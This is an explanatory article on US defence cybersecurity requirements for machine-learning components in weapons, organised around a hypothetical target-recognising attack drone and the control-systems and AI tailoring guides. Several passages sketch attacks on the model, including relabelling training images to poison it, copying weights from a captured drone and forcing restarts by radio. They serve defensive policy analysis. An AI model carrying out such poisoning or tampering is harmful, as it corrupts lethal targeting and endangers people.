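# Cybersecurity requirements for AI components in military weapon systems

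## The weapon, the model inside it and the rules that cover them

Cybersecurity requirements for AI components in military weapon systems are the rules armed forces use to protect a weapon and the machine learning model inside it from theft, tampering and sabotage. Most of the public rules are American. The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, publishes one guide for control systems (machines that sense and act on the physical world) and another for AI systems. The department counts weapons as control systems, so a weapon with a trained model in it falls under both guides.

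The two guides sit below older, more general rules: a federal statute, two departmental instructions and a catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies share. Some of this material binds the people who buy and run weapons, and some is optional advice. A single document can contain both, so telling them apart takes some care.

### A drone with a neural network

A hypothetical weapon, a small attack drone with a camera, will help explain the rules. An onboard neural network searches each frame for objects that look like military vehicles. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program's outputs match a set of examples. When the network finds a possible target, it marks the location in the image, adds a label such as "tank" or "lorry" and sends the image to a console, where a human operator accepts or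 rejects the proposed target. If the operator accepts, a guidance computer steers the drone to the target by controlling its motors and its control surfaces, the hinged flaps that turn it in the air, and a fuze sets off the warhead.

The contractor that supplied the network started with a pre-trained model, which somebody else had already trained on ordinary photographs. Its engineers downloaded the model and, on the contractor's own computers, trained it further on labelled pictures of military vehicles. This happened months before anyone loaded the finished weights onto a drone. An attacker can therefore target the network before it reaches a drone, through the site that hosted the download or through the contractor's computers.

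The Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), or AI tailoring guide, calls the trained network the model and the hardware and software that host it the infrastructure layer. It notes that a model can sometimes inherit protections from that layer. A model largely has to rely on such protections, because a file of weights cannot check a password or encrypt itself.

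### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Congress wrote three security objectives into federal law, and the rest of the rulebook uses them constantly.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who have no right to it. If one of the drones came down without exploding, an enemy technician could copy the weights off its memory chip. The other drones would still fly and recognise targets as well as before, but the enemy would have a working copy of the network and could test paint schemes and camouflage nets against it until it no longer recognised the target.

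Integrity means that only people entitled to alter information can do so. Suppose an intruder on the contractor's computers relabels every picture of one type of rocket launcher as a civilian lorry. The engineers train the network, and it passes its tests because the test pictures carry the same wrong label. In the field, the drone proposes tanks as targets but ignores rocket launchers of that type.

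Availability means that information, and the system that handles it, are usable when needed. Suppose an attacker finds a malformed radio message that makes a drone's onboard computer restart. The restart takes forty seconds, which is longer than the drone's final approach, so a message sent during that approach makes the drone miss its target even though nobody has stolen or falsified any information.

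The network's performance is a separate matter from its security. A network that mistakes a tractor for a tank because the contractor had too few pictures of tractors has failed, but nobody has breached its security. For this reason, the Department of Defense leaves performance expectations out of the AI tailoring guide and refers readers to its Responsible AI Toolkit. The distinction is much harder to make in use. An operator who sees the drone overlook a rocket launcher cannot tell whether too little training data or an intruder is to blame. The Department's own list of possible effects of poor security includes models that make misinformed choices and give biased outputs, which poor training also produces.

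### What a security control is

People pursue the three objectives through security controls, which are numbered safeguards from a catalogue called Special Publication 800-53. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, maintains the catalogue for the whole federal government. Its entries are short and general. Control SR-4 covers provenance, the documented origin and history of a system, its parts and its data. For the drone, that would include a record of which pre-trained model the engineers downloaded, where they got it and what they did to it afterwards. SC-28 covers the protection of stored information, and encrypting the weights on the memory chip would be one way to meet it. SI-7 covers the detection of unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information, which would include checking that the weights on the drone are the ones the contractor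 shipped.

That last check is worth having, but it would not help with the relabelled rocket launchers, because the corrupted weights are the ones the contractor shipped. A control protects against the failure it was written to prevent, and whether it also protects a neural network depends on how someone applies it.

Many controls also have blanks, such as how often to repeat a check. Defence organisations must fill these in with values the Department has set. They must also use its overlays, which are ready-made adjustments to the list of controls for a particular kind of system.

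### The rulebook from top to bottom

CSIAC, a Pentagon information centre for cybersecurity, keeps a one-page chart of the policies in this field. The edition of 4 November 2025 has well over a hundred boxes, which CSIAC sorts into legal authorities, national and federal documents, departmental issuances and subordinate policy. A reader needs only a handful of them for a first understanding of the drone.

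The statute, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), requires the head of an agency to protect the systems the agency uses or operates, including those that a contractor runs on its behalf. Lower-level rules provide the detail.

The Department of Defense (DoD) issues binding policy to its own organisations through instructions. Instruction 8500.01, *Cybersecurity*, requires them to categorise every system by rating how much harm would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability. Instruction 8510.01, *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022), covers the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the stepwise process by which the Department categorises a system, assigns it controls, assesses it, authorises it and then monitors it. The instruction names weapons among the systems that must hold a valid authorisation before they begin operating,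 so the drone may not go into service until an authorising official, who must be a government employee, has accepted its remaining cyber risk. Components below the level of a whole system need an assessment but not their own authorisation.

Instruction 8510.01 applies however the Department bought the system. A programme that failed to start the process at the beginning must still start it later. When officials rate the risk to a system for requirements, buying and testing, they must use the most severe threat to any single component. If the worst threat to the drone is to its network, that threat determines the risk rating for the whole drone, even if its motors and fuze are secure.

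A Department of Defense instruction binds the Department's own organisations, not the contractor who trained the network. The rules apply to the contractor through the contract, because the Department requires its organisations to include specific cybersecurity requirements in it. Congress has also addressed contractors' AI security directly, in the defence act for fiscal year 2026.

Both instructions refer to CNSSI 1253 for the choice of controls. It is an instruction of the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body. An organisation takes the ratings from the categorisation, looks up the matching set of controls in CNSSI 1253 and adjusts the set to its system. The instruction was written for national security systems, a legal class that includes weapons. In an October 2023 memorandum, the Department made its fifth revision compulsory for all defence systems, whether or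 not they belong to that class. CNSSI 1253 is therefore binding for the drone both as a national security system and as a defence system. The committee also has a policy on unmanned systems, CNSSP 28, which it reissued in March 2025. According to CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart*, the policy contains minimum criteria for protecting existing and planned unmanned systems.

### Where the guides stand

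The two guides have a less certain status than anything above them. The Department of War's *DoW Control Systems/Operational Technology Security Requirements Guide* (2026), or control systems guide, dates from 27 February 2026 and expressly covers weapon systems. It is one of a family of security requirements guides, each covering one type of technology. The Department's organisations "must comply" with every such guide that applies to a system, and the control systems guide repeats this obligation for control systems in particular. But a few pages earlier, it lets each organisation determine its own risk tolerance and adjust the guide's requirements to its environment.

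The two passages are probably compatible. The office that buys the drone cannot ignore the control systems guide, but it can change what the guide requires of the drone and must then defend the change to the authorising official. This is roughly "comply or explain", which is weaker than "must comply" suggests on its own.

The Defense Information Systems Agency normally writes security requirements guides, but this one came, as a stated exception, from the secretariat of the advisory group that looks after the RMF. It is also more general than the other guides, and doesn't give specific settings that a drone engineer could apply to a guidance computer. When the Department of War published version 2, it was still planning guides for particular products and overlays with tailored sets of controls.

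The AI tailoring guide is more openly advisory. The Department of Defense describes its content as "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each programme select the measures that are appropriate and feasible. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation, although the Department wants organisations to use it when they upgrade those systems and in their yearly review of controls. The requirements underlying the guide remain compulsory. An AI system needs assessment and authorisation like any other. A programme may not use tailoring to skip steps of the RMF, and it must record its departures in the system's security plan and track any resulting risk until it is closed.

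The programme office cannot field the drone without authorisation, but it can decline controls that the AI tailoring guide recommends. Suppose the guide recommends a control against tampering with training data, and the office judges it infeasible because the contractor will not open its computers to inspection. The office can record that judgement and proceed without the control if the official who authorises the drone accepts the risk. The binding rules therefore require a named person to decide about the network on the basis of a written record, and the quality of that decision depends on how much the person knows about neural networks. Instruction 8510.01 requires authorising officials to have relevant expertise in the technology they authorise. An official can also make a recommended control mandatory by refusing to authorise the drone without it, and the Department warns that neglecting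 the guide's practices could affect a system's operational use.

The AI tailoring guide has since gained more force in one area. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), instruction 8430.01, in effect since 8 September 2026, allows defence organisations to use AI tools to develop the Department's proprietary software only if the makers of those tools built them to the guide's requirements. The rule covers tools such as coding assistants. If programmers used one to write software for the drone's guidance computer, the assistant would have to meet the guide's requirements, but this paragraph would not require the same of the network that picks out the targets. The next paragraph of the instruction applies more widely. It requires organisations to set performance benchmarks for "each AI-enabled capability" and check them before deployment, but it does not mention the guide.

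### One department, two names, and what is in force

An executive order of 5 September 2025, "Restoring the United States Department of War", introduced the name Department of War, and the Secretary issued a memorandum on "secondary titles" on 10 October. In November, CSIAC changed some of the references on its chart and noted that most strategies and issuances had kept their titles.

The Department of War uses the prefixes DoDI and DoWI inconsistently. Its official list, *DoW Instructions*, includes both. The chief information officer's library lists instructions 8500.01 and 8510.01 as DoWI, while the official list has the same two documents as DoDI. Instruction 8430.01 calls the AI tailoring guide a "DoW" guide in the body and a "DoD" guide in the references. Readers can safely treat the prefixes as interchangeable and identify a document by its number and date.

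On 24 September 2025, the Department of War (2025) announced a successor to the Risk Management Framework (RMF), the five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. It criticised the "previous" framework for relying on static checklists and manual processes. *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025), published by the trade publication Breaking Defense, described the construct as a replacement, and the announcement reads that way too.

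A year later, the formal policy still did not reflect the announcement. On 5 September 2026, the Department of War's list still showed instruction 8510.01 with its date of 19 July 2022, and instruction 8500.01 with its date of 14 March 2014 and one change from October 2019. The control systems guide, published five months after the announcement, still relies on the RMF and instruction 8510.01. An announcement does not cancel an instruction, so a programme office preparing the drone for service in the autumn of 2026 would be wise to work to the 2022 text and check the list for changes.

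## Why American guidance treats weapon systems as control systems

The control systems guide covers the drone only if the drone counts as a control system. In the guide, the Department of War adopts a definition that NIST wrote with industrial plants in mind. Under this definition, a control system uses "deliberate guidance or manipulation" to achieve "a prescribed value for a variable". In central heating, for example, the variable is the room's temperature, the prescribed value is the thermostat setting, and the boiler switches on and off to keep the room at that temperature.

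### The drone as a control loop

The Department names five essential parts of a control system, and the drone has all of them. A sensor turns something physical into a signal, as the drone's camera does with light. The controller is the guidance computer, which compares the target's position in the picture with its intended position, the centre, and calculates a correction. The actuators are the motors and control surfaces, which carry out the correction. The process, the part that produces the desired result, is the flight. The human-machine interface is the operator's console.

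In a simple design, the variable is the gap between the target and the centre of the picture, and its prescribed value is zero. The drone turns a little, the camera takes another frame, and the guidance computer measures the gap again. This cycle, which engineers call a control loop, repeats until impact.

The neural network is not listed separately among the five parts. It probably belongs with the sensor, because it turns the raw picture into a position that the guidance computer uses to steer. The loop cannot check that position. If the network marks a tractor as a tank and the operator accepts it, the guidance computer will close the gap to zero as designed, and the drone will hit the tractor.

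The fuze fits the definition less well because it doesn't regulate anything. It acts once, when a single condition is met. But the Department's glossary also covers programmable logic controllers, the small rugged computers that run assembly lines. Their functions include logic, timing and counting, which are similar to what a fuze does.

The Department uses two terms loosely. Its main text defines "controllers" so broadly that the word includes sensors and actuators, while its glossary defines a controller more narrowly, as a device or program that automatically regulates a variable. The account of the drone above follows the glossary. The Department also writes "control systems/OT" throughout, as if control systems and operational technology were the same thing. They overlap heavily, but the Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology*, published in November 2025, has a broader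 definition of OT, also from NIST. That definition covers programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, and some of these only detect a change. A camera mast that watches a road and raises an alarm is OT under this definition, although it doesn't set the value of any variable.

### Three ways to read the scope

The drone meets the definition. The Department's claim about weapons in general is less clear, because its wording can be read in three ways.

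In the broadest sense used in American guidance, a whole weapon is a control system. The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide refers programmes to the control systems guide for priorities suited to weapon systems, "which are considered DoD control systems". The control systems guide's scope statement likewise covers all control systems and operational technology (OT), "including weapon systems", whether operated by the Department or by a contractor on its behalf. *Brilliant at the Basics*, a Department of War page of security advice for small and mid-sized defence suppliers, also describes OT as running "from weapon systems to critical infrastructure controls".

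A narrower reading is that weapons contain control systems without being control systems themselves. This fits the Department of War's introduction to the control systems guide, which describes control systems as "essential to the function of" weapon systems, utilities, medical systems and several other things.

On the narrowest reading, control systems only support weapons from outside. Just after the scope statement, the Department lists the kinds of control system it expects to find, including those "supporting National Security Systems (e.g. weapons systems)". An accompanying diagram has separate boxes for control systems that support weapons, facilities and manufacturing. The word "supporting" fits a missile battery's power supply better than it fits the missile itself.

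The choice between these readings matters most for the neural network. If the whole drone is a control system, the network is a component of one, and the control systems guide's priorities apply to it. If the drone only contains control systems, its programme office could count only the guidance computer, the motors and the control surfaces as such, and argue that the network, which only proposes targets, falls under the AI tailoring guide alone. If the control systems guide covered only supporting systems, it would apply to the charging station but not to the drone.

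### How weapons came into the category

The older texts help to decide between the readings. Before the Department had a guide for control systems, it had a looser category called "platform IT". Instruction 8500.01 of 2014 uses the term for computing that is physically part of a special-purpose system or essential to its work in real time. Its examples include weapons, medical devices, buildings and utility networks. The Department was therefore grouping weapons with building systems before it had either guide.

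The Department of Defense (2021) issued the first control systems guide on 26 January 2021. That guide already contains the definition, the five parts, the remark that control systems are essential to weapons, and the list of "supporting" systems. Its scope statement is nearly the same as the current one but omits the words "including weapon systems". The Department also exempted systems already in the field, asking only that their owners draw on the guide during upgrades where feasible.

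Another release followed in July 2021. By version 2, in February 2026, the Department had added weapons to the scope statement and removed the exemption from it. It had also added "operational technology" to the title.

The whole-weapon reading is therefore the best account of what the Department now means in the two guides. The phrases that favour the narrower readings are left over from 2021, whereas "including weapon systems" is an addition, and probably a deliberate one. The clause in the AI tailoring guide, from July 2025, has the same meaning and was published before version 2. However, the Department kept the older phrases, and a programme office could quote them to argue for a narrower scope.

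The loss of the exemption affects older weapons. The new requirements apply to any assessment that starts after the release of version 2. For systems already under continuous monitoring against the 2021 guide, the Department of War gave owners 30 days to submit a plan and no more than a year to comply. A missile that entered service in the 1990s may fit neither case, because its owners could have relied on the exemption and never used the 2021 guide. The new requirements would most naturally apply to such a weapon from its next assessment.

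### Where zero trust stops

The Department's work on zero trust, an approach to security that trusts no user or device by default and keeps checking each of them, has a different scope. A departmental memorandum of July 2025 directs defence organisations to reach at least a "target level" of zero trust on all their systems, expressly including national security systems and control systems. The drone belongs to both categories.

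The Department of War's November 2025 guidance for OT, however, applies only up to "the boundary of Weapon Systems". In the Department's example, the guidance covers the distribution system that brings electricity to a weapon but not the weapon's internal targeting or firing systems. The Department says it has not addressed OT components inside a weapon and will write separate guidance for weapons.

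DefenseScoop's *Pentagon posts guidance on implementing zero trust for operational technology* counts 105 activities in the document, 84 for the target level and 21 for an advanced level. It reports that these can apply to "some elements of a weapon system", such as its power source, but not to its targeting or firing systems. This summary is fair but slightly overstates the coverage, because the power distribution system in the Department's example is outside the weapon and supplies it with power. For the drone, the guidance would cover the charging station at the base but not the battery on board.

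None of this strictly contradicts the control systems guide. The Department can regard weapons as OT and still want to write their zero trust rules separately, and by mentioning OT components "contained within" a weapon, it accepts that weapons have some. But the Department of War (2025) also separated weapons from OT in slides for a December 2025 conference, which listed information technology (IT), OT, the internet of things, weapon systems and defence critical infrastructure as five domains. The chief information officer's organisation is responsible for the slides and both guides, so one office uses "operational technology" in two senses, and readers have to check which sense applies in each document.

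American guidance treats weapon systems separately for practical reasons. *Zero trust for weapons systems will be a 'heavy lift' for DoD* (Federal News Network, 2024) reports that, as of April 2024, the mandate to reach target-level zero trust by 2027 did not include weapons such as tanks and aircraft. John Sherman, then the Department's chief information officer, called zero trust for weapons systems a "heavy lift". The article describes retrofitting it into some finished weapons as nearly impossible.

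Zero trust was difficult to apply even to ordinary OT. Daryl Haegley, who leads control system security for the US Air Force and Space Force, said in March 2025 that the services had left OT out of their first zero trust plans because they did not know they were supposed to include it. MeriTalk's *Defense Department Secures Zero Trust Efforts for OT Security* reports that his colleagues started with the 91 target and 61 advanced activities for IT and had cut them to about 61 target and 31 advanced. The published list has 84 target and 21 advanced activities, so the number of target activities rose again before November. Adapting the list to weapons would take another round of this work.

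In December 2025 Randy Resnick, senior adviser to the Department's zero trust office, said that a second version of the zero trust strategy would cover weapon systems and would probably appear around March 2026. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon plans to publish zero trust strategy 2.0 in early 2026* (2025) also reports his deadlines for OT, which are the end of fiscal year 2030 for the target level and 2033 for the advanced level, both marked "notional" on the slides. He had no dates yet for weapons. Two months later, MeriTalk's *Military Cyber Leaders Accelerate Zero Trust, Modernization Efforts* still described the Department's weapons guidance as planned.

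Later announcements mention weapons without setting out rules for them. In April 2026 the Department joined civilian agencies in publishing a zero trust guide for OT owners and operators in general. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology* that Kirsten Davies, the Department's chief information officer, said then that the Department was fortifying "interconnected weapon systems". On 8 October 2026 the National Security Agency released an information sheet on zero trust for critical OT. According to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*, the sheet is mainly for the people who own and run networks for national security systems, the Department and the defence industry. The agency set no deadline in its announcement. ExecutiveGov's *Coast Guard Task Force Takes On Zero Trust at Scale* counts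 84 activities in the sheet, 26 of which organisations can carry out now. The Department's target-level list for OT also has 84 activities.

UA.News' *Pentagon names 2030 as target for cyber protection of weapons* gives 2030 as the Department's target for *beginning* to roll out zero trust to OT, weapons and critical infrastructure. Resnick's date for OT was much more demanding, because organisations were to have reached the target level by then. UA.News is relaying a Defense News article, so the difference may come from the retelling. Either way, a programme office preparing the drone in the autumn of 2026 has a general order to adopt zero trust but no public instructions for doing so inside a weapon.

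### National security systems

The drone's onboard computers are also a national security system under federal law, regardless of any guide. Section 3552 of title 44 of the United States Code, part of FISMA, defines a national security system as an information system that an agency uses or operates, or that someone else operates for the agency, and whose function falls into one of several categories. One category is equipment that is "an integral part of a weapon or weapons system", which plainly includes the onboard computers.

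Software further from the weapon may qualify under the other headings, which include intelligence activities, the command and control of military forces, and work critical to the direct fulfilment of a military mission. Congress excluded routine administration, such as payroll and logistics, from the last of these. Systems that handle classified information under certain procedures qualify regardless of their function.

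National security status mainly determines who writes the rules. The Committee on National Security Systems writes them instead of NIST, whose standards do not automatically bind these systems. The control system label has more effect on which dangers the rules prioritize. The label is also much easier to change. The Department could drop weapons from the scope of the control systems guide in its next edition, but it would take an act of Congress to stop a weapon's computers from being national security systems.

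The AI tailoring guide is the better starting point for looking up the statute, because the control systems guide cites sections 3534 and 3542, which Congress replaced in 2014 with the current sections 3554 and 3552.

### Cases at the edge

The AI tailoring guide divides AI systems in use into five cases: hardware on the premises, cloud computing, hybrid cloud, weapon systems and edge computing, which means processing data close to where it arises. The Department of Defense refers the reader to the control systems guide only under weapon systems, so how a programme classifies its system determines whether it is referred there. The heading for that case includes the words "(including autonomous vehicles)". An unarmed supply lorry that drives itself therefore seems to belong there too, which suggests that the Department was thinking about self-moving machines at least as much as about warheads.

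Suppose a missile's seeker, the part that finds and follows the target, has an onboard neural network that classifies objects as warships or decoys. The missile's computer steers by the seeker's measurements, so the whole missile is a control loop much like the drone's. The classifier is a component of that loop even if the system boundary includes only the guidance equipment, because the missile cannot steer without the classifier. It is also a textbook case of edge computing, but a team that looked only under that heading would find no mention of the control systems guide. The weapons heading is more specific and should take precedence.

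A headquarters program that combines video, radio intercepts and written reports to give an officer a ranked list of targets is an information system, because it has no actuator and does not keep any variable at a set value. It therefore belongs under the AI tailoring guide's headings for servers or the cloud. The lethal consequences of a mistake do not change this, because the definition depends only on how a system works. The program would still be a national security system if the officer uses it to command forces.

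The control systems guide makes this case slightly less clear because the Department's examples of control systems include "surveillance systems" and "emergency management systems", some of which only monitor and report, as the headquarters program does. David McKeown, the Department's chief information security officer in 2024, drew a more useful distinction. According to Federal News Network, he said that people sometimes call a support system part of the weapon when it is essentially IT, and that the zero trust mandate for IT should cover it if it runs on a network or as an application.

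A **mission planner** is a laptop program that works out the drone's route before launch. If it prints the route and a soldier types it in, the planner is ordinary IT. If it loads the route directly into the guidance computer, its status is less clear, because it then supplies the prescribed values that the drone will steer by. The Department of War's glossary calls this "supervisory control", where the output of one controller or program becomes the input of another. A planner that kept sending new routes by radio during the flight would be part of the control system under almost any interpretation. A sensible test is whether a person stands between the planner's output and the drone's controls, though the Department does not state a test.

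The contractor's training cluster is not a control system, because it doesn't steer anything and the drone flies without it. Its air conditioning is one, since the Department of Defense lists air conditioning as an example. The control systems guide therefore doesn't cover the computers on which an intruder could relabel rocket launchers in the training data. The Department covers development infrastructure separately, in the AI tailoring guide.

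### Whether the label fits

Near its start, the Department of War's control systems guide describes a fire at a NASA research facility. A security patch stopped the monitoring equipment in a large engineering oven, which caught fire and destroyed the spacecraft hardware inside. The patch also restarted the computer, which interfered with the alarm, so three and a half hours passed before anyone discovered the fire. A routine security measure was able to cause this damage, without any attack, because the computer controlled an oven.

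This is the best reason for treating a weapon as a control system. A forced restart on an office computer loses somebody a few minutes' work, but on the drone it makes the attack fail and may kill people near where the drone comes down. The "control system" label gives security staff who trained on office networks a warning they need about this. Resnick made a similar point about sensors and the equipment that controls water and power. He said operators cannot easily shut such things down in response to an attack, since that would be "a denial of service on yourself".

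Weapon systems also share the timing constraints of control systems. The Department warns that some control processes run too fast or too regularly for people to manage, and that some need their computing close to the sensors and actuators to avoid delay. Both are true of a drone in its final approach. Any onboard safeguard, such as checking the weights or decrypting a message, has to finish within the time the control loop allows.

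Supporters of the classification can also point out that weapons, like power stations, have long service lives and old equipment that is hard to take apart. According to UA.News, Patrick Thompson, who is responsible for infrastructure at the US Coast Guard, has said that certifying a gun system takes 15 years and that some hardware changes require opening a ship's hull. This argument works for ships' guns but is much weaker for cheap attack drones, which may be obsolete in a few years and whose makers may retrain the network far more often than a water company replaces a pump controller.

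The first argument against treating weapon systems as control systems is that the guide draws its examples from infrastructure and industry. The Department of War's list of control systems that support its work covers power networks, air conditioning, water levels, chemical filters and pharmaceuticals, but no weapons. The three types of system the guide then explains come from water distribution, oil refineries and car assembly lines. They do not include flight control or missile guidance, though both are clearly control engineering.

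The recommended five-level architecture similarly comes from the Department's design criteria for control systems in buildings, which HPAC Engineering's *Design Guidance for Cybersecuring Facility-Related Control Systems* describes as almost five years in the making. The Department admits that the architecture will not suit every control system and offers it as a way to understand the concepts. Some of the advice that follows still assumes a building or a plant. For instance, it calls for at least a logical separation between the control network and the corporate network, but a drone in flight has no corporate network. The weapon's engineers would have to adapt this advice themselves, perhaps as a barrier between the radio and the guidance computer.

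The services' experience also tends to come from bases rather than weapons. The Department of the Air Force (2024) treats protecting control systems as part of its civil engineers' job of running and protecting bases. Federal News Network reports that Haegley's team tried out zero trust at Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany, where it pursued 38 of the 91 target activities to protect five water systems and two wastewater systems. That knowledge is useful, but a weapon's programme office would be unlikely to seek help from the people who run a base's water systems.

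Attack drones also run on a very different schedule from water plants. The Department of War explains that availability often comes first because processes run continuously and operators must schedule outages days or weeks ahead. A drone may spend two years in a crate and then fly once, for twenty minutes. Its owners have plenty of time to take it apart, inspect it and update it while it is in storage, so the guide's caution about interrupting a system makes little sense until the drone is in use.

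The most serious mismatch concerns the enemy's physical access to the machine, since most control systems are on fenced sites. In its zero trust guidance, the Department of War suggests adding locked doors, badge readers, cameras and patrols to digital safeguards, and it warns that those safeguards may fail if an adversary gets physical access. Such access would be an emergency at a waterworks, but it is an ordinary result of using attack drones, which are meant to fly to where the enemy is and will sometimes land there without exploding. The Department has other rules for this problem, including a directive on anti-tamper measures, which are meant to hinder an enemy who takes a captured weapon apart, but treating a drone as a control system does not show a programme office how pressing the problem is.

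Classifying the drone as a control system accurately describes how it works but poorly describes the conditions in which it will be used. A weapons overlay is the obvious remedy. The Department's November 2025 guidance already cited overlays for facilities and manufacturing, but version 2 of the control systems guide, published three months later, shows a weapons overlay only in a diagram of planned overlays.

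## Which security priorities apply, and where they conflict with those for AI

Budget, weight and computing power limit how much security a drone can have, so its programme office has to decide which protections come first. In the control systems guide, the Department of War explains that availability and integrity matter more than confidentiality on a control system, whereas confidentiality may matter most on a traditional IT system. The safety of people and the environment is also very important because a control system acts on the physical world.

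The Department has turned this view into five "mission objectives": availability, integrity, human safety, environmental safety and physical security. They are meant to help the programme office decide what to work on first. They do not replace the usual three objectives, and the office still has to rate confidentiality, which is not among the five, when it formally categorises the drone.

### What the five objectives ask for

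**Availability** means keeping the system running at its intended level, within the desired time and without interruption. The Department of War asks organisations to patch their systems, monitor them, duplicate critical equipment and plan for outages. These plans set a recovery time objective, which is the longest acceptable outage, and a recovery point objective, which is the maximum acceptable age of the backup used to restart. The acceptable outage could be several weeks for a drone in a crate, but it is a fraction of a second for a drone in its final approach. A forty-second restart would be too slow during that approach, but a standby computer that takes over at once might be fast enough.

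The Department defines **integrity** as the ability to "execute the correct instructions using the correct data at the correct time". This is wider than the federal definition it also quotes, which is mainly about improper changes to information. For example, an unaltered target position that reaches the guidance computer a second late has integrity under the federal definition but not under the Department's. The delay is also a failure of availability, so the two objectives overlap. To protect integrity, organisations should verify software, firmware and information, watch for unauthorised changes to data, remove old and duplicate data, and back up the system's configuration.

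**Human safety** means preventing injury and death from a cyber incident. The main requirement is a systematic process for predicting how the system will behave in each safety-critical failure, fault or human error. The Department also asks for training and incident response plans. It describes **environmental safety** in almost the same words and gives a chemical spill into a water source as one example. The closest equivalents for the drone are probably a battery fire and explosives left in a field.

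**Physical security** means keeping unauthorised people away from the equipment and preventing damage and tampering. Organisations should list the physical assets they depend on and make sure guards understand what they are guarding. This objective applies much better to the drone's depot and launch site than to the drone in flight.

### How the priority matrix works

The Department of War applies the five objectives to a list of security activities from the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST publishes for organisations of all kinds. The framework has five functions: Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each function has categories, and each category has numbered activities called subcategories. PR.AC-1, for example, is the first activity in the Access Control category of the Protect function.

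The result is a 48-page matrix with a row for each activity and a column for each objective. One dot means low priority, two moderate and three high. A low rating doesn't make an activity optional, because the key labels single-dot activities "Low Priority / Other Implemented Subcategories".

Another column lists suggested practical measures at three levels. For access control, the low level includes managing credentials and protecting physical access. The moderate level adds disabling unused credentials and, where feasible, requiring multifactor authentication for remote access. The high level adds monitoring for unusual credential use and, where feasible, disconnecting the system from outside networks. These levels depend on how critical the control system is, whereas the dots show how relevant an activity is to an objective. The Department uses low, moderate and high for both, so a hurried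 reader could mistake three dots for an instruction to adopt the high-level measures.

These eight rows show how the ratings vary:

| Activity | Availability | Integrity | Human safety | Environmental safety | Physical security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR.AC-1: manage credentials | moderate | high | low | low | high |
| PR.AC-2: control physical access | high | high | high | high | high |
| PR.DS-1: protect stored data | low | high | low | low | low |
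| PR.DS-4: maintain adequate capacity | high | low | low | low | moderate |
| PR.DS-5: protect against data leaks | low | moderate | low | low | moderate |
| PR.DS-6: check software and data for changes | moderate | high | low | low | low |
| PR.MA-1: carry out and log maintenance | moderate | moderate | high | high | high |
| RC.CO-1: manage public relations | low | low | moderate | low | low |

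The Department uses the credentials row as its example. Credentials are a high priority for integrity, because somebody with a stolen login could change a system's settings or data, but a low priority for environmental safety. Physical access is a high priority under all five objectives, because an intruder beside the equipment could stop it, alter it, start a fire or cause a spill.

Some of the matrix's low ratings make sense only in a plant. It rates credentials and integrity checks as low priorities for human safety, below public relations. In a plant, a stolen password is less likely to kill anyone, because a boiler may have a mechanical valve that releases excess pressure no matter who has logged in. On the drone, someone with the operator's credentials could accept a target, and altered weights could lead the network to propose the wrong people as targets. The drone's programme office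 should therefore not copy those two ratings.

### What the ratings add up to

Of the 97 rated rows, 45 have a high rating for availability, 45 for integrity, 28 for physical security, 21 for human safety and 16 for environmental safety. Availability and integrity are both rated high in 38 rows.

The Department of War's ratings in the guide do not put availability ahead of integrity, although the department says elsewhere in the guide that availability is often the primary objective. In the Data Security category, which applies most directly to a file of weights, integrity has five high ratings out of seven and availability has two.

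The lower totals for safety mean only that fewer of the framework's activities seemed directly relevant to it, not that the Department puts uptime above people's lives. Fourteen rows are rated high under all five objectives, and eight of those are about planning for, understanding, containing or recovering from incidents. The same fourteen rows account for two-thirds of the high ratings for human safety and all but two of those for environmental safety, so the matrix contains little advice specific to safety.

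The Department also gives a written reason for each high rating, but these reasons are often weaker than the ratings. It says that mapping data flows matters for human safety because data pathways are increasingly vulnerable to a loss of *availability*. Its reason for assessing risk refers to a failure of availability under all five objectives. Under environmental safety, it says that organisations need to know the impact of events to maintain *human* safety. The Department seems to have written one set of reasons and adapted it for the other objectives without making all the necessary changes. A programme office can use the matrix as a checklist, but it will have to work out for itself why a given activity matters for a drone.

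### An older framework with no supply chain rows

The Department of War cites version 1.1 of the Cybersecurity Framework, which NIST published in 2018. NIST released version 2.0 in February 2024, two years before the current control systems guide. Version 2.0 adds a sixth function, Govern, which includes a category for managing risks from suppliers. The Department bases its use of the framework on Executive Order 13800 of 2017, which tells agencies to use the framework or any successor document.

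The matrix is older than version 1.1. Its 97 rated rows match the 98 subcategories of the original 2014 framework, except that ID.BE-5, on resilience requirements, is missing. None of the ten subcategories NIST added in 2018 has a rating. Two of them, PR.AC-6 (confirming people's identities) and PR.AC-7 (authenticating users and devices), appear as blank rows, and the other eight are missing. Most likely, somebody rated the 2014 list and later editors updated the citation without finishing the ratings.

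The matrix omits the entire supply chain category, ID.SC, which accounts for five of the missing subcategories. Under this category in the 2018 framework, an organisation should identify and assess its suppliers, put security requirements into their contracts, check that they comply and plan with them for incidents. For the drone, one obvious use would be to assess the site from which the contractor downloaded the pre-trained model.

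Some of the rated rows mention suppliers. One covers an organisation's understanding of its own role in the supply chain and is rated moderate at best. Another covers monitoring outside service providers and is rated high for integrity. Neither requires examining a supplier before using its product. The federal catalogue's supply chain controls, such as SR-4 on provenance, still apply to the drone, but a programme office that planned its budget from the matrix alone would find no row for examining suppliers in advance.

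The other three missing subcategories also matter for a weapon. They cover checking hardware for tampering, handling reports of vulnerabilities, and building in mechanisms such as failsafes so that a system can withstand adverse conditions. There are smaller mistakes too. The matrix omits ID.BE-5, but the Department's later explanations list it as a high priority for availability, integrity and physical security. PR.DS-3, which covers tracking equipment through removal and disposal, is rated moderate for physical security in the matrix but high in a later summary.

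The Department of War presents these ratings as "an example" of how an organisation can set priorities, and says it may update them as it learns how useful they are. The drone's office can therefore raise the rating for integrity checks or add a supply chain row without asking for an exemption. Until the Department publishes its planned weapons overlay, each programme office will have to make these corrections on its own, and two offices with similar drones could easily set different priorities.

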